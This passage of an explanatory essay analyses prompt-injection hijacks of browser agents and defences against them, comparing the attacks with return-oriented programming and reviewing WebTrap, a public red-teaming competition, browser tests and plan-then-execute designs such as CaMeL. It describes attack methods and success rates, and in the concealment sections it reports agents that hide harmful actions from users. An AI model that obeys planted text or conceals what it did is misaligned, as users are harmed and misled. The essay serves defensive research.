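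The attack also worked on other models, with success rates of 91.7% on GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B, 75% on Kimi K2 and 50% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four models date from 2025, and Liu and colleagues didn't test that year's strongest models.

### Defences that stop the detour and damage the task

Liu and colleagues tried five defences on the 24 long GitLab tasks. Three of them add text to what the agent reads, either warning it about planted instructions or reminding it of the user's task. The other two use a second copy of the DeepSeek model as a filter, which splits pages into segments and removes any that look like an injection. The stricter filter does this on every page, and the lighter one only on pages that already seem suspicious. These are the results with one run per task:

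| Defence | Agent began to pursue the attacker's goal | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Warning at the start | 91.7% | 29.2% | 58.3% |
| Warning repeated at every step | 91.7% | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Reminder of the user's task at every step | 100% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Lighter filter | 58.3% | 4.2% | 50.0% |
| Stricter filter | 37.5% | 4.2% | 58.3% |

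The warnings and reminders rarely stopped the agent from starting the detour, but they often stopped it from finishing, which matters a great deal if the last step sends a credential to the attacker. Both filters did better, cutting attack success from 66.7% to 4.2%, or from 16 tasks to one.

Utility under attack also fell, from 75% with no defence (18 of 24 user tasks) to between 50% and 58% with a filter (12 to 14 tasks). Chance could explain part of this drop. The file tasks are much stronger evidence that the filters reduce utility, because the filters stopped every attack there but the agent completed none of the users' tasks. Presumably the filters were removing text that the agent needed.

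An attack counted as successful on a task if it achieved the attacker's goal in at least one of the agent's three tries. By this measure, attacks succeeded on 22 of the 24 tasks without a defence, three with the lighter filter and one with the stricter filter.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack binds the two goals together so tightly that standard defences can't restore normal operation. That is fair for the five defences they tried, which all change what the agent reads, but they didn't try one that compares the agent's actions with a plan.

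### Hiding the detour from the user

A hijack is harder to notice when the agent still finishes the user's task, but the user may still find out. An agent could deliver the right answer and also report that it had created an access token. Liu and colleagues' measures don't distinguish this case from one in which the agent doesn't mention the token.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which concealment was part of the goal. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with support from AI developers and from British and American government institutes.

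In each of the competition's 41 scenarios, participants wrote text for one fixed spot in something the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the final answer hid it. Seven scenarios used only the first check, so in some of the 8,648 successes the final answer may not have hidden the action.

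Attacks sometimes succeeded against every model. The success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. It was 4.8% for Kimi K2 and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants also succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1, which is closely related to the model in the WebTrap tests, in every scenario where they attacked it.

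Eight scenarios involved computer use, in which the agent works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. These scenarios are the closest to browser agents, and their overall rate was 3.13%. Rates varied more between models than in the competition as a whole, from 1.1% for Opus 4.5 to 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The competition's rates are much lower than WebTrap's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the competition's are shares of all attempts, including experiments that participants abandoned without submitting them for judging. An attacker on the open web would care more about how often a good attack works once they have found it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on the other models, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and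 on nine models.

In other respects the competition favoured attackers. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action to trigger. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, and warn against reading them as rates for real deployments.

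The two checks also give a rough estimate of how often a harmful action stayed hidden from the user, which varied a good deal between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer passed the second check in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 seldom carried out the action, but when it did, its final answer passed the second check about 24% of the time.

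A concealed success in this competition isn't always a mid-task hijack, because the final answer only has to look normal. The agent that leaves the deadline out of its summary hides the attack but does the user's task badly, since the user asked for urgent emails and didn't get the most urgent one.

*What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies why some hijacks stay hidden. It splits the attack success rate into a covert success rate, for attacks that leave no trace in the agent's final reply, and an overt success rate, for attacks that are visible in it. The agents in the study used tools such as email and file access.

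Whether a run was covert or overt depended on what the agent did straight after the injected action. In covert runs, it returned to the user's task before stopping, while in overt runs the attack was the last thing it did. The paper attributes this difference to the agent's final reply, which tends to summarise whatever the agent has just been doing.

In the shop example, the agent still has to do the calendar steps after the newsletter detour. Those steps are its most recent work when it writes to the user, which might explain a reply such as "I've added the delivery date" that leaves out the newsletter change. If the agent had changed the newsletter setting last, it might well have mentioned it. This explanation doesn't require the agent to be trying to deceive anyone.

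An attack designed to raise the covert rate, the share of runs that end in an unreported success, reached 33.7% on Qwen3-235B. The strongest existing attack was not designed for this purpose, but its rate was only 3.3 percentage points lower, at roughly 30%. Defences that added warnings to the prompt lowered the attacks' overall success rate, but the new attack kept its advantage over the older ones.

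Most agent products let users review a record of the agent's actions, which would include the detour. Dziemian and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice, because the records are long and complicated. An average hijacked WebTrap run has 16.6 steps, which someone who suspected a problem could manage to review, but a user who has just received the right answer has no particular reason to look.

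### Browsers that people already use

All of these experiments took place in simulated settings. Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined what an attacker could reach in seven browsers on the market if an injection worked. They tested the browsers by hand in late January and early February 2026, using web pages they built.

The study centres on the same-origin policy, a rule browsers have enforced since the 1990s that prevents one website from reading or changing another's content, even when one page is embedded inside the other. For example, an advertisement on an email site can't read the emails around it. But a browser agent that reads the whole screen, as a person would, can see both and type what it read in one into the other.

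Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that when a user asked about a page, four agents read content embedded from other sites: ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Brave's Leo, Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Firefox's AI mode didn't appear to pass embedded content to the agent. But Edge was the only product whose agent read several tabs from different sites without the user's explicit permission.

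Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete data theft on Atlas. When a user asked for a summary, the agent entered content from an embedded site into a form that sent it to the attacker. The theft depended on the embedded site's cookie settings and on whether it allowed other sites to embed it. For the other three products, they showed that the same conditions existed but didn't complete an attack. They tested only whether the agents responded to instructions on a page and didn't look for sophisticated injections.

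Their central conclusion is that in these products, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They advised users to be cautious with all agentic browsers, especially Claude for Chrome, because it can also run its own code inside web pages. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner said in the University of Washington's account of the work.

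Of the developers, Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report, saying it didn't contain a full end-to-end injection attack, and Perplexity later declined it too. According to the university, Anthropic and Firefox never replied.

The same study describes how a detour could happen long after the agent reads the planted text. Some agents store condensed notes from earlier sessions, and Roesner says some of them mixed information from different sites. An agent might ignore a page's instruction at first, save it to memory without a record of its source, and follow it during a later task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the conditions for this attack but didn't demonstrate it in full.

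Anthropic's published figures on its agent's resistance to injection have improved quickly. In tests of its Chrome extension with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that an attacker who adapted to the defences succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards.

With the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker's success depended heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing the model's February 2026 system card (the developer's report on its tests and risks), reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts. Repeated attempts are realistic on the web because an attacker who plants a page gets another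 attempt with every agent that reads it.

Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting injections, including in browser use. According to The Decoder, attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

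These are large improvements over the models that Liu and colleagues hijacked, and over anything available when Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests. However, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate of about 2% could still produce a result of zero out of 129. The scenarios also come from attacks the developer already knew about, whereas participants in the public competition kept finding new ones until the end.

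Other developers have published much less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose about their agents, found no agent-specific safety evaluations and no third-party testing for Comet. Once a user starts a task, Comet runs without the approval steps that ChatGPT's agent has for sensitive operations, so the user gets no prompt that would give them a chance to notice that the agent has been diverted.

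## Where the comparison with return-oriented programming holds and where it fails

In both return-oriented programming and a mid-task hijack, the attacker supplies only data, and a trusted system does the harmful work with operations it already had. Control-flow integrity worked well against return-oriented programming, at least with an exact control-flow graph and a shadow stack. Whether a similar defense would work against a mid-task hijack depends on which parts of the two attacks correspond.

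| Return-oriented programming | Mid-task hijack | What matches | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadget | Permitted action, such as a click | Both exist before the attack, and the system may run them | A gadget is a leftover fragment, while an action is a complete operation that developers meant the agent to use |
| Attacker's data on the stack | Text planted in a page | Both arrive as data and affect what runs next | Stack data lists exact addresses, while page text can simply describe a goal |
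| Return address | The model's choice of next action | Both set the next step during the run | A processor goes wherever the address points, while a model may ignore the planted text |
| Resumed execution | Resumed task | The user may see a normal result | A ROP attacker has to restore what the program needs, while the agent still has the user's request in its context |

Stack data and page text are more alike than they may seem. *Persistent Data-only Malware* (Vogl, Pfoh and colleagues, 2014) stresses that in data-only malware the instruction pointer never points to anything the attacker brought in. "Data-only" means that the malware adds no code, though it still changes the control flow. Planted text doesn't run in the browser either, and can affect the browser only through the actions that the developer gave the agent.

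### Harmless steps and harmful sequences

The strongest similarity is that there can be good reason to allow every step of the attack. Roemer and colleagues argue that ROP defeats the category of defences that try "to prevent malicious computation by preventing the execution of malicious code". A scanner that checked LOAD, DOUBLE and SAVE one at a time would find three harmless pieces of the program, just as a monitor that checked a hijacked agent's clicks one at a time would often find nothing wrong.

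Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, apply the ROP analogy to coding agents that use third-party tools. In their main example, one tool can read private credentials but has no network access, and another can send messages but is not allowed to read credentials. If an agent runs them in turn and passes a file between them, the credentials can leak, even though neither tool contains malicious code.

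In tests, unprotected agents running Google's Gemini Flash models completed most chains of this kind. Five scanners that examine tools individually before installation flagged none of the tools. Each tool was harmless on its own, so this doesn't mean the scanners were badly made. The harm came from combining the tools, and the scanners never examined the combination.

*Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes "chain-oriented prompting", which takes its idea and part of its name from ROP. It splits a harmful goal into requests that each look safe. Lin and colleagues tested it on GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, in two scenarios with ten runs each, and the model carried out the harmful action in most runs. They think the model checks whether each request makes sense locally but does little checking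 of the whole. Ten runs per scenario on one small model are weak evidence of how often this would work on a current browser agent. The attacker in this test also wrote everything the model read, whereas the author of a web page controls only part of an agent's context.

Other researchers have applied the word "gadget" more broadly. In *Towards Hijacking the Actions of Large Language Model-based Applications* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the gadgets are pieces of information already stored in an application's database. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, by Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, describes "return-to-tool" attacks, which are closer to mid-task hijacking. In these attacks, planted text makes an agent misuse its approved tools. Park compares the tools to gadgets and the planted text to the chain that connects them.

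The name "return-to-tool" is perhaps more accurate than the comparison with gadgets, because it echoes return-into-libc, the older attack that called whole library functions. A tool that sends email, or even a click on a "save" button, is more like a library function than like two instructions at the end of one. Roemer and colleagues note that many researchers now use "return-oriented programming" for both attacks, but the distinction affects what a defender can learn from a single step. A defender can't tell from an instruction that adds two numbers why a program is adding them, but an action that creates an access token is suspicious in a task that only involves reading a travel site.

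Single-step checks can therefore catch more in an agent than in a processor. *STAC* (2025) studies chains of tool calls in which only the last call is harmful. A monitor that recognised that call as dangerous could stop the attack without knowing about the earlier ones, but the earlier calls create a context in which the last one looks innocent too.

The newsletter detour in the shop example is harder to catch because changing a newsletter setting is only wrong if the user didn't ask for it, so a check has to compare the action with the user's request. Some defences for multi-agent systems already do this by checking whether each call to another agent is related to the original objective and likely to further it. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* describes attacks that got past such checks, even when advanced models performed them. The paper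 attributes this to vague definitions of what counts as furthering the objective and to the checker having only part of the context. Its defence, ControlValve, borrows from control-flow integrity and generates graphs of the permitted control flow.

### No memory error to fix

A ROP attack needs a flaw in the program, usually a memory error. Developers can fix the flaw once they find it and can also make it harder to exploit. Vogl and colleagues describe one method, StackGuard, in which the compiler puts a random value called a canary between a function's variables and its return address. Input that runs past the end of the variables overwrites the canary before it reaches the address. The program checks the canary before the function returns and stops if the value has changed.

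An agent reads page text by design, so there is no equivalent flaw to fix. Planted text arrives where page text belongs in the context, without overwriting anything. A canary has a known correct value, but a web page doesn't, because the user sent the agent there to find out what is on it. Park likewise calls return-to-tool attacks "not a bug you can patch".

Address randomisation, which hides the locations of the gadgets, doesn't carry over well to browser agents either, because an attacker can describe a button in ordinary words and leave the agent to find and press it. In the WebTrap experiments, the agents often completed the attacker's goal in the restricted area even though the attacker didn't know what that area looked like.

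### A processor executes, a model interprets

A processor carries out the chain exactly if the addresses on the stack are right, but the program will probably crash if one of them is wrong. An agent follows an attacker's chain less reliably, but an error is less likely to end the attack because the agent can try another link when the first one leads nowhere.

Liu and colleagues describe the agent's choice of action as a draw from a probability distribution. In slightly simplified notation,

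aₜ ~ π(a | g, hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where aₜ is the action at step t, π is the model's way of choosing actions, g is the user's goal, hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier pages, actions and reasoning, and oₜ is the current page. Planted text enters through oₜ and then stays in the history. The user's goal is still there at every step.

A model may refuse to do what the attacker wants, whereas an ordinary processor runs a gadget regardless of what the previous gadgets did. In the GPT-OSS-20B study, the simplest chain failed because the model refused the last step, and Lin and colleagues had to change the attack before it worked. Developers can therefore train a model to resist, a defence with no counterpart in ROP. Anthropic has reported falling attack success rates, which suggests that such training helps.

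But Park points out that unpredictability also helps the attacker, who only needs one attempt to work. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts on the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but a refusal rate that sounds high can still give poor protection.

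Planted text sometimes steers an agent almost as reliably as an overwritten return address steers a program. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) tested what happens when an agent retrieves malicious text from its own memory. The agents always chose the expected tools when their memory was empty or harmless, but they chose the wrong tool in nearly every trial when it contained malicious text. The text could also change the order in which they used their tools. These results show that a probabilistic system isn't necessarily hard to control, though the rates may not carry over to browser agents, because the agents tested called named tools rather than clicking through web pages.

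### A goal instead of a chain

A ROP attacker has to find the gadgets, put them in order and write down the address of each one, because a processor can't work out what the attacker wants. With a browser agent, the attacker can state a goal in plain language on a web page, and the agent will work out which clicks to make. This looks more like giving a new program to an interpreter, software that reads instructions as text and carries them out, than like reusing fragments of an existing program.

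*AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents over long tasks, distinguishes "intent hijacking" from "tool chaining". In intent hijacking, the attacker persuades the agent to take on the malicious task directly. In tool chaining, the attacker divides the task into calls that look harmless and leads the agent through them. ROP is a good comparison for tool chaining but a poor one for intent hijacking. The WebTrap attack combines elements of both, since planted text led the agent towards the restricted area but the agent worked out many of the steps inside it.

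Defenders can't protect an agent with a list of known bad sequences, because the same goal can lead to different clicks on every run. A list of permitted transitions, like the one in a control-flow graph, doesn't require them to predict which clicks an attack will produce.

The interpreter comparison raises a problem for control-flow integrity, which relies on W⊕X to stop an attacker from running data as code. A language model has no such protection, so text on any page it reads can act as new instructions.

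However, an attacker usually can't add new *actions*, which is what matters for a check on them. The developer sets the list of actions, and text on a web page can't add to it. Whatever an attacker persuaded the agent to try would still pass through a check placed between the model and the browser. The exception is an action that runs code, which Claude for Chrome has. A graph that permits "run code" as a single step puts almost no limit on what the agent may do.

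### Getting back to the user's task

*Hiding in the Particles* (2020) shows how much care it takes for a program to continue normally after a ROP chain. It uses ROP chains to obfuscate programs, making them hard to analyse. Each chain replaces an ordinary function, so the rest of the program has to work afterwards. The chain must restore the stack pointer and leave the right values in any registers the program will use again. It must also preserve the processor's status flags (which record such things as whether the last result was zero) if the program will read them later.

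Vogl and colleagues came closer to a mid-task hijack. They called earlier return-oriented attacks on the operating system "one shot", meaning that the chain did one job and finished. They built a rootkit that used hooks, which divert the system to the attacker's chain whenever it reaches a certain function. A hook normally hands control back afterward, so the computer could keep working while the malware ran repeatedly.

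A hijacked agent does not need this repair work, because the planted text never overwrote the user's request. The request is still in the context and unfinished, which may be enough for the agent to go back to it.

The WebTrap results offer some evidence for this. Liu and colleagues' planted text encouraged the agent to resume the user's task, so those runs can't show what it would have done without encouragement. But they describe earlier attacks as direct takeovers, which don't guide the agent back. Under the most successful of these, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 33 of 126 runs on long tasks, and in 22 of those 33 it also finished the user's task. Under WebTrap, it finished the user's task in 60 of the 72 runs where it completed the attacker's goal. Guidance seems to help, but most of the hijacked agents finished the user's task without it. The sample is small, and in the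 earlier attack the attacker had the advantage of knowing the user's exact task.

The agent's context, though, still contains the planted text and a record of the detour. This puts the user at risk because the text can influence later steps, but it also leaves evidence for anyone who checks. A careful ROP chain can undo its changes much more thoroughly.

The word "return" is misleading here because the violation happens at a different point in each attack. In ROP, the hijacked returns are the violations, and a shadow stack catches them because they don't go back to the true caller. In a mid-task hijack, the violation happens earlier, when the agent leaves the user's task, and the return to that task is what the user would want. A check that only verified that the agent had returned to the right place would therefore miss the detour.

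### SQL injection and the missing boundary

Most people in the field started by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases, rather than to ROP. The term "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, comes from that comparison. SQL is the language that programs use to query a database. If a website builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the database may run any SQL commands in that text. The standard fix is the parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database can't run the text as a command.

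In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that agents need the same fix, a firm separation between instructions and page text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that a database treats commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark page text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but they are adding a distinction that isn't built into the model. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, but David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a comparable fix.

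W⊕X separated code from data, and ROP got around it. Similarly, even if a model could never mistake page text for an instruction, false information on a page might still lead it to the wrong action.

### Script injection and malware

Script injection fits the idea of an agent as an interpreter better than return-oriented programming does. In its best-known form, cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page on a trusted site, for instance through a comment, and visitors' browsers run it as if the site had written it. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, made this comparison after turning AI security tools against the people running them. The tools were inspecting websites for weaknesses, and they followed instructions in the text that malicious sites sent back.

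Cleaning untrusted content before the interpreter sees it is a reasonably good defence for scripts, which have to follow a strict syntax. Ordinary language has no such syntax, and David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. More flexible filters can remove text that the agent needs, as they probably did in the WebTrap file tasks.

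*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, script injection and attacks on the operating system's command line. It finds important similarities with script injection, because both compromise a whole application and can end with the attacker running code. Of the four, only prompt injection has an unpredictable outcome. The paper mainly argues that many recent attacks have grown into a kind of malware, which it calls promptware. Promptware can pass through seven stages, including getting text into the model's context, surviving into later sessions, spreading to other systems and doing the final damage.

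The paper reviews 36 incidents and studies from 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 of the attacks covered four or more stages according to the abstract, but at least 15 according to the introduction. The table of individual cases supports the higher number. The paper's definition excludes attacks that rely on memory corruption, so it excludes ROP.

The malware comparison leads to a defence with barriers at every stage, so that an injection that reaches the model still can't persist, spread or do much harm. This makes sense for an assistant with long-term memory and access to a company's email, but it helps less against a short detour. The newsletter change takes only a few clicks and doesn't need to use memory or spread, so it would never encounter most of the barriers.

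### The confused deputy

David C prefers the comparison to a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. The newsletter detour fits this comparison well. The person who planted the text can't change the user's account settings, but the agent can, because it is logged in as the user. The comparison also applies whether the attacker gives the agent a complete goal or directs it one click at a time.

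Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage they can do while confused. The limits should come from deterministic code, not another model. A check on the order of an agent's actions could be one such limit, and restricting its privileges is another.

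Shah and Kathrotia began with the ROP analogy, but their defence for coding agents restricts privileges instead of comparing the sequence of tools with a control-flow graph. It gives short-lived permissions to one tool at a time, tracks where confidential data goes, and has the operating system enforce the limits. In their tests it stopped nearly all the attack chains, and agents could still complete 98% of normal developer tasks. A browser agent is harder to restrict this way, because a single tool such as `left_click` can do almost anything the user can.

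David C also mentions a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. In the shop example, the agent reads pages that may contain text from strangers, so it would have only a stranger's privileges. It couldn't change the newsletter setting, but it also couldn't save the delivery date in the user's calendar. To finish the job, it would need an exception for the calendar, and the only trustworthy basis for one is the request the user typed before the agent read anything.

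## Fixing the plan before the agent reads the web

The developer's instructions and the user's request are the only text in a browser agent's context that an attacker had no chance to write. The agents described so far are reactive, meaning they choose each action after reading the latest page. In the alternative design, plan-then-execute, a model that has seen only the request writes every step in advance, including what to do if a page isn't as expected. Ordinary software then carries out only those steps.

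Fixing the plan in advance is the closest thing agents have to control-flow integrity. The plan takes the place of the control-flow graph, and it is finished before any of the attacker's text arrives.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed an early version of the idea in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, a blog post about assistants that can read a user's email and act on it. The pattern splits the work between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, called the controller, passes things between them.

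Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as `$VAR1` and returns only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize `$VAR1`, the quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then sends a command to show `$VAR2` to the user. An instruction hidden in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which has no means of acting on it.

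Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on, because a category name can't contain a new instruction.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

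Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found a further problem and built a system called CaMeL to address it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the problem with one of the researchers' examples. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is somewhere in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it has taken the right steps.

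In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Fixing the program in advance protects the control flow. To help protect the data flow, a purpose-built interpreter runs the program and tags each value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. If the program would email a document to an address from untrusted notes, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user to approve it.

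The tags are useful only if someone writes rules about them and keeps the rules up to date. Users may also have to approve so many actions that they stop reading the requests. Even so, Willison considered CaMeL the first credible defence, because it doesn't depend on a second model to recognise attacks.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat these ideas as separate design patterns. In their version of plan-then-execute, the plan is a fixed list of tool calls, such as reading a calendar and then emailing the boss. In code-then-execute, the model writes a program, which can also contain conditions and calls to a quarantined model. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so their patterns deliberately limit what an agent can do.

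### A plan for the shop order

A program for the shop task could look like this, if the shop and the calendar both offered named operations:

```
orders = shop.list_orders()
if orders is empty:
    tell the user and stop
page = shop.open_order(newest of orders)
date = reader("When will this order arrive?", page)
if date is not a valid date:
    tell the user and stop
calendar.add_event("Parcel arrives", date)
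tell the user the date
```

Here, `reader` is a call to the quarantined model. The program has two branches, and the interpreter chooses between them based on the list of orders and the answer from `reader`.

The newsletter detour can't happen in this program. The shop may well have an operation for changing that setting, but no line calls it. If the order page contains the same planted text, that text goes only to the reader, which can only return an answer. An answer such as "open the settings first" isn't a valid date, so the program stops. The attacker can still get a false date into the calendar or prevent the task from finishing.

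Three of the four conditions for control-flow integrity hold here. The plan comes from a trusted source, because the planner received only the user's request and the list of operations. Page text can't alter the interpreter, and the interpreter carries out every action, so it controls every transition. Transitions don't need separate checks, because the interpreter can make only those the program specifies. The interpreter also keeps its own record of its place in the program, which page text can't alter. This record serves as a shadow stack.

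Fixing the plan is not enough to protect an agent if the model that reads the pages can still use tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a user's account number, reads an email and displays a summary. The plan does not include fetching a web page, but the model that writes the summary can fetch one. Text planted in the email gets that model to request an address on the attacker's site that includes the account number.

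Dongol proposes a "fence". When the agent first reads untrusted content, the fence permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. Dongol gives computer-checked proofs that this prevents planted text from leaking anything the plan wouldn't have disclosed anyway. The main result assumes that each injection makes a single call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys it. If the tools are withdrawn later, an attack can succeed before they are gone.

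A fence would be awkward for the shop task, because the agent has to write to the calendar after it reads the shop's page. The dual-model design avoids this problem by giving the reader model no tools. An injection can then only corrupt an answer, although that answer could contain private data if the question did. Dongol's proofs are about leaks, so they don't cover a hijack that changes a setting without disclosing anything.

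### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

The shop program is short because its operations have predictable results. An agent that works through a screen has to deal with cookie notices, sign-in pages and buttons in unexpected places. A reactive agent can adapt to these when it sees them, but a planner that must not see the screen has to prepare for them in advance.

Foerster and colleagues tried this in January 2026 and revised their results in June. Their planner writes a Python-like program, and a separate vision model handles the program's queries about the screen. One function returns a description of what is visible, and another returns the coordinates of a particular button or link. A third compares the description with what the planner expected and returns "OK", "FAIL" or "UNKNOWN". The instructions tell the planner to observe the screen, verify its guess and only then act.

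In one test, the user wanted to browse the natural products database, starting from a page on drugs.com. GPT-5 wrote the whole program for this without seeing the screen. The program first checks whether the screen shows a website, the desktop or an empty search page, and has a different branch for each. If there is a cookie notice, it tries four descriptions of the accept button. On a website, it tries the site's own search box, then searches the wider web if the results look irrelevant.

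Foerster and colleagues compared such plans with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use named tools for tasks such as banking and email. These are the averages per plan:

| Type of plan | Lines of code | Tool calls | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named tools (AgentDojo) | 51.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Computer use, without the observe-verify-act method | 71.6 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| Computer use, with the method | 213.3 | 41.1 | 39.7 |

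Plans for the Chrome browser were the most complicated, with 50.8 tool calls and 52.3 branches. On any given attempt, about half the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that don't run. The planner also has less control over which branch runs than it does in AgentDojo plans, where 79.4% of the branch conditions depended only on values inside the plan, such as a loop counter. The figure was 9.4% for computer-use plans made with the new method.

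On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system solved 35 within three attempts with the extra branches and 11 without them. Those 11 were mainly short jobs, such as changing a font size.

Foerster and colleagues' main test of how much the protection reduces performance used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model solved 109 OSWorld tasks as an unprotected agent with a limit of 15 steps. The protected system, with Sonnet 4.5 as its vision model, solved 31 of those 109 tasks (28.4%) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9%) within five attempts.

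The second figure favours the protected system because it counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts worked. A real user would need a way to tell which attempt that was, and on a live website the failed attempts might also have posted or bought something. But the choice of tasks favours the unprotected agent, because the test includes only tasks that it had already solved. It might not solve all 109 on a second try.

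Foerster and colleagues report that with a small open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the protected system outperformed the ordinary agent by up to 19%, but this compares three attempts by the protected system with one by the ordinary agent. Of the 339 tasks that the benchmark could score properly, the ordinary agent solved 60 in a single attempt, while the protected system solved 51 on its first attempt and 77 within three.

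The planner seems to matter much more than the vision model. With three very different vision models, the system solved between 65.0% and 68.3% of the same 60 tasks within five attempts. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10 and the other seven solved between four and six each. All these models date from 2025. The researchers expect the method to improve as planners get better at reasoning, so current models would probably lose less performance than these did.

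### The cost of planning one step at a time

Writing the whole plan at once also took much less compute than writing it a step at a time. Fides, a related design from Microsoft, calls the planner again before each action. It keeps untrusted text away from the planner by replacing the results of earlier actions with the names of the variables that hold them.

On the 17-task set, the CaMeL-style system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. The Fides-style system used 29.6 times as many because it sent the growing history back to the planner at every step. Model charges were $5.40 for the CaMeL-style system and $76.07 for the Fides-style system, excluding the vision model, which the researchers ran on their own hardware. On the 60-task set, the CaMeL-style system solved 65.0% of tasks within five attempts, and the Fides-style system solved 66.7%.

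Fides also needed a change that weakened its isolation. A planner that receives no results can't respond to a failed check, so Foerster and colleagues let it receive yes-or-no answers. In principle, enough of these answers could reveal everything on a page. To limit this, they capped the number of steps and how often the planner could reuse the same hidden value. A CaMeL-style program can branch on such an answer without showing it to the planner.

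### Why a click is a poor label for a step

The fourth condition is that the labels in the graph identify what each step does. A plan made of clicks doesn't meet it, because the effect of `click(x, y)` depends on what the page has put at that position.

Suppose the shop plan used clicks, with one line to find the link to the newest order and another to click it. The vision model supplies the coordinates after looking at the page. If something on the page misleads it into returning the position of the settings link, the interpreter clicks there, and the agent ends up in the account settings without departing from the plan. It probably won't change the newsletter option, because the next line looks for a delivery date. But a single wrong click can do damage if it buys or deletes something. An attacker can also use misleading content to choose which of the plan's branches the agent follows,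 which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering.

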